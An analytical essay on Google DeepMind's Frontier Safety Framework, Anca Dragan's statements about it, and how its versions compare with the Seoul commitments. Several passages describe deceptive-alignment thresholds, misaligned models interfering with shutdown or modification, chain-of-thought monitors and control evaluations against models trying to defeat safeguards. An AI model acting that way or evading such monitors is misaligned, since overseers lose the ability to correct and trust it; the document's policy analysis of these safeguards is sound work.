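# Anca Dragan's public account of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

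## Dragan's role, the Framework and Google's promises at Seoul

The Frontier Safety Framework (the Framework) sets out how Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory and the developer of the Gemini models, looks for dangerous capabilities in its most powerful models and what it does when it finds them. The company published the first version in May 2024 and has revised it three times since, most recently in April 2026. A few days after the first version appeared, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), voluntary promises that the British and South Korean governments secured from sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul. Anca Dragan leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and helped introduce the Framework to the public. Her account of its purpose can be compared with the document, the Seoul commitments and Google's conduct since.

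### Dragan's position

Dragan came to AI safety from robotics. *What to optimize for*, the abstract of her invited talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, traces her career from doctoral work on the motion of robot arms, through her laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and the self-driving car company Waymo, to Gemini. The common thread she identifies is what a system should optimise, a question she came to regard as harder than how to optimise it. She alone wrote the abstract, and it does not mention the Framework.

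In July 2026 FAR.AI's profile page *Anca Dragan* listed her as Director of AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind and Associate Professor at Berkeley. me.sh's *Anca Dragan*, a third-party profile and a weak source, adds that she is on leave from the professorship. The management above her changed in 2026. Google announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Demis Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, would take over as the senior vice president in charge.

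Dragan co-signed two announcements of the Framework, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) and *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The posts are good evidence of what she was willing to endorse in public, but because they were co-signed, she may not have written any particular sentence in them. The Framework is also the work of more than one director's staff. Shah and Farquhar (2026), two of her colleagues on the laboratory's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, recall in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team did much of the relevant work around the time of the first version, and that the effort has since spread to a large number of teams across Google.

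### How the Framework works

In 2024, Dragan and colleagues described three steps: identify the capabilities that could lead to severe harm, test models regularly for signs that they are approaching those capabilities, and apply a mitigation plan once the tests show such signs. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps these steps in the same order and adds more procedure.

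The first step produces Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs, the levels at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, analysts start with a severe harm, trace the main routes by which a model could contribute to it, and identify the minimum capability the model would need. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an archived copy of the first version, lists among the original cyber CCLs the ability to let an amateur carry out sophisticated attacks of the kind that disrupt critical national infrastructure. The reasoning was that such attacks now demand expertise at every stage, and a model that supplied it would remove the main obstacle.

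The current CCLs cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and machine learning research, where a model might accelerate AI development beyond what society can manage. The company treats machine learning research together with misalignment, the risk that a model acts against the intentions of the people who run it. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe.

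The second step is the early warning evaluation, a test meant to show that a model is approaching a CCL before it reaches it. For each CCL, the company sets an alert threshold slightly below the level itself, which may draw on expert judgement as well as test results. The gap between the threshold and the CCL must be wide enough to cover any progress the model makes before the next round of testing. In 2024 the company aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Testers also try to give the model the tools and extra computing time that a capable user would give it, because a model tested without them may appear less capable than the systems people later build with it.

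Crossing an alert threshold leads to a closer assessment of the model and a response plan. It does not by itself stop a release. Most plans centre on mitigations, but if the assessors judge that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the threshold. Doing so is sensible when a test turns out to have been too easy, though outsiders cannot check the decision without seeing the reasons for it.

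Mitigations, the third step, come in two kinds. Security mitigations protect a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from theft. Someone who has the weights can remove most of the model's safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each CCL, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. Deployment mitigations guard against harmful use or behaviour of a model in service: safety training, monitoring, action against abusive accounts, user verification, and rewards for people who report weaknesses.

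When a model has reached a CCL, the company must also prepare a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the severe risks tied to that CCL have been reduced to an acceptable level. The term has had its current role in the Framework since version 2.0, which Google DeepMind announced in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). In the current procedure, the safety case supplements a residual risk assessment, which estimates the risk left after mitigation. An internal governance body reviews the safety case and the risk assessment before external release and, for CCLs in machine learning research, also before high-risk uses inside Google.

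The body applies what can be called risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which the company may develop a model further or deploy it. A model that has reached no CCL or TCL passes automatically. One that has reached a CCL passes only if the company judges that deployment mitigations have made the remaining risk acceptable and that security is adequate. So Google DeepMind writes the safety case, sets the standard and decides whether the case meets it. It concedes in the Framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Outsiders learn the outcome mainly from the safety reports that Google DeepMind publishes for its frontier models and from the summaries in its model cards, which describe each model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

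### What Google promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments date from 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists "Google / Google DeepMind" among the sixteen signatories. It quotes Tom Lue, then general counsel and head of governance at Google DeepMind, as saying the commitments would help establish best practices among leading developers, and does not mention Dragan.

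AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments in full. They have eight numbered clauses and set no penalties. The first five clauses cover risk management.

In clause I, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the lifecycle. The promise is unconditional for assessment before deployment, but assessment before and during training applies only "as appropriate". Companies should also consider results from outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate".

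Under Clause II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, would be intolerable, and monitors how close its models come to them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk, and seek input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate. The home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Google this is the United States, although DeepMind was founded in London and Britain co-hosted the summit.

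In clause III, companies promise to describe how they will choose and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds, including strong security for unreleased model weights. In clause IV, they promise to set out explicit processes for when a model meets or exceeds a threshold, and to continue developing and deploying only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme case, where mitigations cannot achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

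This is the strongest promise in the document, but its force depends almost entirely on the thresholds each company sets for itself under clause II. Companies may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of deployment, provided that it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. Google's CCLs plainly qualify as capability thresholds, but they fit less well with clause IV. Monitoring and account bans can make misuse less likely, but they don't remove the underlying capability, so a model that has reached a CCL will generally stay there whatever mitigations Google applies. Clause IV requires the risk after mitigation to stay below the threshold, so Google needs a second standard for how much remaining risk is too much. In the current Framework that standard is the phrase "acceptable level", which the internal governance body applies case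 by case. The hardest question in comparing the two documents is probably whether such a standard counts as a threshold in the sense Google accepted at Seoul.

In Clause V, signatories promise to keep investing in the measures set out in the earlier clauses. In Clause VI, they promise to adhere to the first five clauses, and to develop and keep reviewing internal accountability and governance, with assigned roles and sufficient resources.

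The last two clauses concern outsiders. Under clause VII, companies promise to tell the public how they carry out the other commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, such as their home governments. Under clause VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models, their safety frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. The words "if at all" mean that a company can keep this promise without involving any outsiders, as long as it says so.

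In the preamble, Google and the other signatories also affirm that they will publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations, as model cards have traditionally done. They may change their approach as the science develops, but they must do so openly and give their reasons. That condition has applied to every revision of the Framework since.

The preamble also sets the deadline. Signatories were to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which was held in Paris in February 2025. The British government read this as a duty only for companies that had not yet published one. Its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, issued on 22 May 2024, includes the words "unless they have already done so".

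### The order of events

Google had already done so when it released version 1.0 on Friday 17 May 2024, four days before the commitments. Albergotti (2024) reported the release that morning in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, for the news site Semafor, and noted that Google would discuss the Framework in Seoul the following week. Version 1.0 therefore cannot have been a response to the final Seoul text.

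It is unclear from the dates whether Google's negotiators had drafts of the commitments by then. A simpler explanation for the resemblance between the two documents is that both draw on "Responsible Capability Scaling", an approach already under discussion. Dragan and colleagues wrote that the Framework followed this approach, and version 1.0 lists its components: identify the capability levels that bring heightened risk, detect when models reach them, prepare mitigations in advance, and involve outside parties where appropriate. Most of the Seoul clauses elaborate on one of these components.

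METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, found that three of the sixteen signatories had published detailed policies before Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind was the third to do so, according to the Frontier Risk newsletter's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Companies with no framework had until the Paris summit to produce one. Google had already published its framework, so the remaining question was whether the contents satisfied the clauses of the Seoul commitments.

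Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025. Three days later, new signatories were added to the UK government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai, and placed the Paris summit in the following week. Version 2.0 was therefore the first version Google issued after accepting the Seoul text, and it arrived just inside the deadline. In the announcement, Google DeepMind called the commitments "an important step" and said it hoped the new version would build on them. From that version onward, it is fair to compare the Framework's wording with that of the promises. Version 1.0 shows what the company was prepared to publish before it made them.

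The four versions, with the dates that Google DeepMind gives for them, are these:

- Version 1.0, 17 May 2024. Dragan signed the announcement, with Helen King and Allan Dafoe.
- Version 2.0, 4 February 2025. The announcement has no byline. Its closing credits name five developers of the update and nine people who led the work, Dragan among the nine.
- Version 3.0, 22 September 2025. Dragan signed the announcement, with Four Flynn and Helen King.
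- Version 3.1, 17 April 2026. There was no separate announcement. The company added a short passage on TCLs to the September 2025 post, where it stands under the original byline of Flynn and colleagues. Dragan's name is therefore attached to it, but whether she had a hand in the added lines is unclear.

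## What Dragan has said the Framework is for

Dragan and colleagues signed the two announcements and a 2024 summary of her team's research, and she discussed the Framework without them in a podcast interview in August 2024. Her account of the Framework's purpose stays fairly steady across these statements. The one large change is that in 2024 it was mostly about people misusing powerful models, and by September 2025 it also covered models that act against their operators.

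### Preparing for risks that had not arrived

Dragan and colleagues introduced the Framework in May 2024. They wrote that the severe risks it addressed were "beyond the reach of present-day models" and hoped that practice with the Framework would help the company prepare for them. They called it "exploratory", expected it to change significantly, and aimed to have the first version fully in place by early 2025. Albergotti reported a looser target the same day, writing that DeepMind planned to start using its auditing tools by 2025.

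The three signatories also said the Framework would complement the company's alignment research, which trains models to act in accordance with human values, and Google's existing responsibility practices. The Framework itself dealt with what a model would be capable of. In three of the four original risk domains (autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity), the main aim was to judge how far "threat actors" could use a model to cause severe harm. This is surprising for autonomy, where a reader might expect some concern about a model acting on its own. In the fourth domain, machine learning research, the signatories worried about runaway progress and that a capable model might help other dangerous models spread.

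Dragan and her co-signatories acknowledged in the post that stronger mitigations might slow innovation and put useful capabilities out of many people's reach, so a mitigation plan should take account of a model's overall benefits and where the company meant to deploy it. Under the Framework, then, Google weighs risks against benefits. The promise Google made at Seoul four days later instead requires the remaining risk to stay below a threshold, however useful the model is. The post does not specify any test result that would lead Google to hold a model back.

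As evidence that the plan was workable, they pointed to tests that the company's Frontier Safety Team had built and tried on its best models, with an emphasis on models acting as autonomous agents. The team had also explored ways to estimate how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and had collected predictions from expert forecasters. An early warning depends on such estimates, because a record of failures doesn't show when a model is about to succeed. Albergotti thought the published Framework gave little detail about how the tests would work, and doubted that anyone yet knew whether the technology was good enough. He also noted that critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky had a more basic doubt, about whether people would recognise a superintelligent model in time to do anything about it.

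### The admission about commitments

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) summarized their team's work in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, published that August and republished in October. They conceded to critics that the Framework "doesn't include commitments", explaining that the science was at an early stage and that best practices would have to evolve. They argued that this omission mattered less than it seemed because "what we care about is whether the work is actually done". As evidence, they said Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities and published the results, which they considered sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. They had also reported such tests for Gemini 1.0 and for Gemma 2, a smaller open model, and took pride in setting the standard for transparency.

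This is a reasonable defence of the testing. Outsiders learn much less from it about the rest of the Framework, because a model that poses no extreme risk never tests the company's response. Shah and colleagues conceded that they were still working out which mitigations should go with which CCL, but claimed to have shown that responsible capability scaling can work at a large technology company as well as at a small start-up. They had a fair point about the difficulty, since Google runs its frontier models in many products and must coordinate many more teams than a company with one chatbot. But their claim of success was premature, because in August 2024 the Framework was still a pilot.

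One reader replied beneath the August post that the lack of commitments was alarming. In the Framework, the company undertakes to draw up a response plan once a model passes the early warning tests. The reader called this "a baseline of zero" for safety, because nobody outside the company could tell what the plan would contain. The reader also asked when the science would be mature enough for promises, and what the company needed to learn first. Without an answer, the appeal to early science seemed to the reader like a request for unconditional trust. The reader added that if the science is that immature, this is a better reason not to build the technology than not to make promises about it, and that a company that builds it anyway should be able to state exactly what would make it stop.

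"Zero" is too harsh, because Version 1.0 named particular capability levels and gave target intervals for testing, which outsiders could hold Google to. But the reader was right about the response to a dangerous result, and the objection about timing is even stronger. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan gave no condition under which they would consider the science ready, so they could use the same reason to withhold commitments indefinitely.

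The three authors' defence also omits a promise Google had made three months earlier, at Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep within its thresholds. That promise is very close to what the reader was asking for, and citing it would have been the natural reply.

Another reader asked whether the team was confident that its early warnings would leave enough time for security measures that are slow to set up, such as vetting staff and securing a supply chain. The answer depends on how quickly models improve, which Shah discussed later.

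### Shah's case against promises

Shah later defended the Framework's caution at much greater length in an interview recorded in December 2025 with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit. He stressed that the opinions were his alone, so they should not be attributed to Dragan, although she is his manager and co-wrote the earlier passage.

Shah uses "commitment" to mean a written promise to do something in future and not change one's mind. He thinks research moves too fast for that. Two or three years earlier, he recalled, people liked the idea of adding papers and blog posts about alignment to a model's training data, so that the model could later help with alignment research. Opinion has since shifted towards filtering such material out, because a model might learn from it how to act like a malicious AI, or learn the details of the safeguards its developers plan to use. A company that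 had committed to including the material would now be stuck with a bad policy.

Shah also thinks commitments don't work, because a company that wants to escape one will find a way. His example is Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy is its counterpart to the Framework. He remembered the first version using the word "commit" often, and later versions replacing much of that language with something weaker. (The host, Rob Wiblin, added after the recording that Anthropic's third version had mostly dropped the term.) Google's first Framework never used the word, according to Shah, and people called the document weak for it. He considers it the more accurate guide to what the company was going to do. He said Google is "very paranoid about commitments", so he finds its statements easier to trust than those of Anthropic or OpenAI.

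The argument works well against promises to use a particular technique, but less well against the promise critics most want, which is to stop if the risks cannot be brought low enough. That promise concerns an outcome, so it does not go out of date when a training method does. The Anthropic example also supports both sides. Anthropic could soften its policy, but because the original promise was in writing, outsiders could see the change and complain. A company that promises little will rarely break its word, so keeping its promises is weak evidence of safety.

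Shah would rather have outsiders check what companies do. He would prefer third-party auditors who spend a long time on the details, have substantial access to the company, and publish a report, probably with some passages removed. Failing that, he would like better public scorecards. His favourite is AI Lab Watch, run by Zach Stein-Perlman, who has criticised the Framework's text. Outside checks fill a gap in the August 2024 defence, because if what counts is whether the work gets done, someone other than Google has to be able to find out.

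Auditors need access, and Wiblin asked why a company could not at least commit to providing it. Shah thought this promise was better than most, but still saw ways it could backfire. The results of tests on chemical or biological weapons are themselves dangerous, and many outside evaluators probably have weaker information security than Google. A company might also have good reason to protect its research secrets. These difficulties are real, but they leave the company to decide how closely anyone may inspect it.

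Wiblin also asked an audience member's question about whether Shah's team can veto the training or release of a model it considers unsafe. Shah said it cannot. The team's role is advisory, and if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagreed with its recommendation, Pichai's decision would stand. Shah disliked the question's premise that safety staff and the company are adversaries. In practice, he said, he would take a concern to Dragan, and if she agreed, she would pass it up with a recommendation not to launch. He said she started as head of safety and became co-lead of Gemini post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a finished model behaves. That position gives her considerable influence over the product and presumably a stake in releasing it.

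Shah defended the idea behind early warnings on the grounds that he expects AI capabilities to grow fairly smoothly. If there is a good margin below the CCL, a test of the previous model, or a test from a month ago, is enough to clear the next one. He said this had been the Framework's approach from the start. He thought that requiring fresh tests before every release would mainly make testers rush, because launch schedules are so tight.

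He allowed that AI systems that do AI research could make a great deal of progress in a few months. He also allowed that a model's inclinations, unlike its abilities, may shift sharply from one version to the next, so a safety case that relies on a model's good behaviour does need new tests before release. His general position is coherent, but it is debatable whether an inference from an older model's results counts as the pre-deployment assessment Google promised at Seoul.

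### Safety as part of the design

Dragan spoke without co-signatories in *AI Safety...Ok Doomer*, an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast presented by the mathematician Hannah Fry and released on 28 August 2024. The episode notes direct listeners to the May announcement and to the research paper on the capability tests. *Lessons from Anca Dragan*, an online compilation, paraphrases several of her remarks, so it is a guide only to the gist of what she said.

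According to the compilation, Dragan compared AI to a bridge, which people want to be both safe and useful from the start, rather than having safety added afterwards. She also rejected the division between those who work on AI's present harms and those who work on catastrophic ones, and said her team deals with both. The Framework covers only the catastrophic risks, and determines what the company should monitor and evaluate as more severe capabilities emerge. It does not cover other parts of her programme, such as using AI to improve the feedback that people give to models, and getting models to behave well in new situations where they cannot keep asking a person.

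The signed documents support this picture. Shah and colleagues listed three groups in Dragan's organisation: one for the safety training of current Gemini models, one for differences in people's values and viewpoints, and the AGI Safety and Alignment team, which handles the Framework. They described the purpose of the Framework work as finding out whether models can pose catastrophic risks at all. They also admitted that this work, together with their research on overseeing models and interpreting their internal workings, did not necessarily amount to a systematic way of addressing risk. The Framework was never meant to be Google DeepMind's entire safety effort, and it would be unfair to judge it as if it were. The bridge comparison suits safety training better than it suits the 2024 Framework, in which the mitigation plan applied only after a model had passed an early warning test.

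Dragan hardly mentions the Framework in her talks. It does not appear in the compilation's notes on "Optimized Misalignment", her 2024 talk at a FAR.AI workshop, or in her abstract for her 2025 keynote on what to optimise. According to the compiler's paraphrase, she argued in the workshop talk that a capable model may well know what people want while its developers have no way to make that knowledge its goal, and that the big risks come once a model can pursue the wrong goal coherently in unfamiliar situations.

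### Misalignment joins the account

Her public account of the Framework took up the concerns of those talks in September 2025. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the third version would address future scenarios in which a misaligned model interferes with its operators' ability to direct it, modify it or shut it down. The previous version had taken what they called an exploratory approach, with warning levels for when a model starts to think deceptively. They now added procedures for models that reach the CCLs for machine learning research. They considered such a model dangerous because someone might misuse it and because it might take actions that nobody directed. They also wrote that developers would probably have built it into their process for making and running other AI systems.

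This moved part of the danger inside the company, so Flynn, King and Dragan extended safety case reviews, which until then had been done before public launches, to large internal deployments of these models. Shah explained in his interview a few months later that a misaligned model can do more damage inside the company, where it has many kinds of permissions, than outside, where it has no access to its own weights. Tests before a public release do little to reduce that threat, because staff may already have been using the model by then.

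The post also partly answers the "baseline of zero" complaint. In 2024 a dangerous result led to a plan with unknown contents. In 2025 Flynn, King and Dragan could point to a procedure, the safety case review, but they did not explain what Google would do if the safety case fell short. They committed to a scientific and evidence-based approach, which is much looser than a promise to act in a particular way.

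The account also added a critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation. It replaced the warning that mitigations might slow innovation and limit access with the principle that precautions should be proportionate to the severity of the risk. It also said the company applies some safety and security measures as part of ordinary development, before a model reaches a CCL, which is closer to the bridge comparison.

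Dragan's latest statement on misalignment is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a July 2025 paper she wrote with many researchers from several laboratories and institutes. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers argued that overseers can read this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They acknowledged that some misbehaviour will slip through and that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile, and they urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

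In 2026 Dragan took up the theme with Shah in an essay, *The case for reasoning transparency*, on the website of the DeepMind Institute. The institute is a platform for writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the platform opened on 16 September and that its directors listed the loss of control over future self-improving systems among their concerns. Shah and Dragan argue that people can watch for scheming and deception by reading a model's written reasoning, and that they must strive to keep this possible.

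Overseers may learn what a model is trying to do by reading its chain of thought, which CCLs cannot show because they are thresholds for what a model could do. Google DeepMind published the two announcements as company posts, but the Institute says its essays "should not be read as Google's official view". The essay's call to keep models' reasoning readable is therefore Shah and Dragan's own and does not bind Google.

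## What the four versions of the Framework say

Only the Framework itself shows what Google has promised under it. None of its four versions is a contract, so a statement in them can bind the company only in a weaker sense, by being clear enough that an outsider could later show the company had not done what it said it would. Since May 2024, Google DeepMind has made its rules for releasing a dangerous model more binding in this sense, and its rules for testing during training and for halting development less so.

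### Version 1.0

Google DeepMind began with seven CCLs in four risk domains. The autonomy CCL described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. In biosecurity, one CCL covered helping amateurs make known biological threats, and the other covered helping experts make new ones. The two cyber CCLs covered sophisticated attacks by amateurs and fully automated attacks on poorly defended organisations. In machine learning research, the lower CCL described a model that could greatly speed up the work, and the higher described one that could do all of it for a fraction of what human labour costs.

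The company was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as raw computation, so a developer that doubles the computation and finds a method three times as efficient has increased its effective compute sixfold.

If a line of models grew from 1 unit of effective compute to 36, testers would run the evaluations at 6 units and again at 36. Models can change a great deal between tests, so Google DeepMind wanted evaluations that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from a CCL. If the dangerous capability would appear at 30 units, the warning zone starts at 5, and the test at 6 catches it. If it would appear at 40, the zone starts at about 6.7. The test at 6 may then find nothing, in which case the first warning comes at 36, when the model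 is only a tenth short of the CCL. Making the warning zone as wide as the testing interval guarantees that one test falls inside it, but does not guarantee much time to act on the result, although the quarterly tests of fine-tuned models might help. Someone must also be able to tell at 5 units what the line will be able to do at 30.

Version 1.0 also says, surprisingly given the later argument over commitments, that if a model passed the warning tests before suitable mitigations were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The aim was that no model would reach a CCL without appropriate security or be deployed at a CCL without appropriate safeguards. This partly answers the reader who complained in August 2024 of "a baseline of zero". But the additional protocols could be as modest as more precise tests, and nobody could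 say what "appropriate" meant. The company described five levels of security and four of deployment safeguards without assigning any of them to a CCL. It said that how to achieve the highest deployment level, preventing all access to a capability, was an open research problem.

That gap was the main complaint in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, which Zach Stein-Perlman posted in May 2024. Stein-Perlman thought the testing plans were reasonable but noted that the company often used the word "aim" and never used "commit". He thought it was worse that the text was too imprecise to commit to, because it did not tie specific safeguards to specific test results. He also objected that the company was only "exploring" outside involvement and did not promise to publish its results or even to announce that a model had crossed a threshold. The CCLs seemed high to him.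 He judged that reaching six of the seven would be a very big deal by ordinary standards and that about four were relevant to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. But he acknowledged that nobody can call a threshold too high without knowing what safeguards apply below it.

Most of this matches the document. Stein-Perlman was right, for example, that some developers could still access model weights on their own at every security level except the highest. He was dismayed to find the "status quo" at level 0 because he had assumed that Google's security was already around level 2 or 3. His inference that Google was at level 0 is doubtful, because the company describes that level as industry standard controls, which may differ from its own. He also does not discuss the sentence about putting models on hold, which is the closest version 1.0 comes to the commitment he wanted.

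### Version 2.0

Google DeepMind filled much of the gap in February 2025. The announcement put security first, and the new version of the Framework gave every misuse CCL a security level on RAND's scale. Models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or with cyber attacks got level 2. A model that could substantially accelerate AI development got level 3, and one that could automate it got level 4.

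The ranking is based on who might steal the weights and what they could do with them. A poorly resourced group would gain most from a model that helps with weapons, but is unlikely to be able to steal it. Defenders against cyber attacks may improve as fast as attackers. But someone who stole a model that automates AI research could use it to quickly develop all the other dangerous capabilities.

Google DeepMind recommended these levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply, added that its own security may often exceed them, and kept the right to adjust them. It went further in the overview, writing that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". In its announcement, Google DeepMind argued that one company's security does little good if others have none, but left out this condition. The argument is fair for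 stolen capabilities, but it was remarkable to place such a condition on the whole Framework, because Google's promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy models with unmanageable risks does not depend on what its rivals do. The company dropped the sentence from version 3.0.

The rule on release was much firmer. General release of a model at a misuse CCL "takes place only after" a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. An outsider with the right evidence could show that Google had broken this rule. But it covered only general release, which the company defined as public deployment for production use without significant restrictions, so a restricted trial could come before the review. Version 3.0 closed most of this gap by extending the rule to external deployments generally.

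Version 2.0 also contained the company's first approach to deceptive alignment, its term for the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. It set two CCLs. A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that nobody can rule out its undermining human control. As a remedy, the Framework proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. Developers would check the monitor with a control evaluation, in which a red team tests whether the safeguards would hold against a model trying to defeat them. A model reaches the second CCL when the monitor can no longer pass this evaluation.

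The company was candid that it had no remedy for that second level, only research under way. The Seoul promise exists for cases like this, but the deceptive alignment section does not include a rule against deploying such a model. The whole approach was explicitly exploratory, and its steps are phrased as things AI developers "should" do.

The new text was weaker than the old in two places. Google DeepMind dropped the sixfold interval and said instead that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". It also wrote that a response plan "may involve" putting a model on hold, whereas in 2024 it had written that it "would" do so or take other steps. The company also removed the autonomy domain, explaining in a footnote that the deceptive alignment section now covered most of the advanced risk and that ordinary deployment safeguards would be enough against misuse.

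### Version 3.0

In September 2025 Flynn and colleagues wrote that they had sharpened the definitions of the CCLs. That claim needs some qualification, given how two of the CCLs have been worded over time.

| Version | Help with serious cyber attacks | Faster AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | An amateur can carry out sophisticated and severe attacks | Research at a leading laboratory speeds up significantly, for example to three times the pace of algorithmic progress |
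| 2.0 | High-impact attacks cost a tenth as much as with 2024 AI tools, or less | AI progress is substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast |
| 3.0 and 3.1 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | AI progress is substantially faster than historical rates |

Expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, is closer to what matters than the cost of an attack. Making an attack ten times cheaper may be harmless if it rarely succeeds. But outsiders could check the numbers, and Google DeepMind did not replace them with others. At Seoul, Google agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company's analysts may still be able to do so with the detailed scenarios they have developed, but readers of the Framework cannot.

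The company described the new CCL for harmful manipulation as exploratory and recommended only security level 2 for it, reasoning that such harm would develop slowly and that society has its own defences.

The document extends safety case reviews to large internal deployments, as Flynn and colleagues announced, and uses the same firm words, "only after". It also states that the company conducts a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. This is firmer than an intention to test regularly, but it ties the assessment to release, whereas the sixfold interval had tied it to training. The document no longer includes the language about putting development on hold.

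### A model that reaches the cyber CCL

Version 3.0 was the first to contain explicit risk acceptance criteria. For example, if Google trains a model that crosses the alert threshold for cyber attacks, and the closer assessment shows it has reached the CCL, two conditions apply, one about security and one about deployment.

Security comes first in practice because it applies even if the company only wants to keep developing the model. The recommended security level is 2. If the model's protection is below that level, the company may still judge it adequate, for example because it matches the protection others give similar models. The company may also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, which would make protecting them from theft unnecessary.

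The company must also judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an appropriate level before it releases the model outside Google. Engineers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add monitoring and write a safety case. The criteria don't specify how often the safeguards may fail. If testers still get past them in one attempt out of fifty, for example, the governance body has to decide whether that is good enough by considering the scale of the release and the record of actual misuse, among other things.

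Google DeepMind may also consider what models are already on the market. If another company offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own adds little risk, since attackers can use the other one. A Google model that failed the review could therefore pass it later with the same safeguards if a competitor had released such a model in the meantime.

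This is a reasonable way to estimate the harm that one release would add, but it is clearly weak as a safety standard, because if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the level of safety for all. It also fits badly with the promise at Seoul, because a competitor's carelessness can reduce the risk Google adds without making the total risk tolerable.

If the safety case fails, Google may not release the model to outside users, but it may keep developing it, since the deployment condition is "required only for external deployment, not further development". This is sensible for a model whose danger is misuse, because it can do little damage while outsiders cannot reach it, so what matters during development is preventing theft. But at Seoul Google promised that in the extreme case it would not develop such a model either, and the only thing in the criteria that can stop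 development is a security standard that the company can relax on its own judgement.

The criteria were also looser than they look, because the company introduced the two conditions with "if, for example", which left room for other grounds for acceptance. Google DeepMind deleted "for example" in version 3.1, which tightened the criteria slightly. It also spelled out that a misuse CCL does not require deployment mitigations for internal use, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by staff.

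Under version 3.0, a model that reached a misalignment CCL would not have faced even these conditions. Google DeepMind kept the two levels from the deceptive alignment section but called them illustrative and attached no acceptance criteria. In February 2025 it had believed that monitoring a model's chain of thought was "an effective mitigation" at the first level, but by September it called monitoring "one possible mitigation". Flynn and colleagues' account of the new version, with its emphasis on misaligned models, is accurate about the machine learning research CCLs, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that a model's capacity for deception now triggered binding rules.

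### Version 3.1

The April 2026 version appears to be the latest. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported on 23 September that Google DeepMind still listed no newer version. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses CCLs and TCLs separately, which matches the structure of version 3.1.

The higher security standard applies to the CCLs for CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation. Security Level 2+ starts from RAND's level 2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access, checks of training data for tampering, and a team ready to respond to incidents at any hour. The Frontier Risk newsletter's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a close reading by a member of the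 Centre for the Governance of AI writing in a personal capacity, welcomes the change and says the company "commits to" it. That wording is too strong, because Google DeepMind still only recommends the levels and may still accept less if others do. The reasons printed beside the levels have also barely changed. The entry for CBRN weapons still explains why the most likely users would be bad at theft, which is an argument for the old level.

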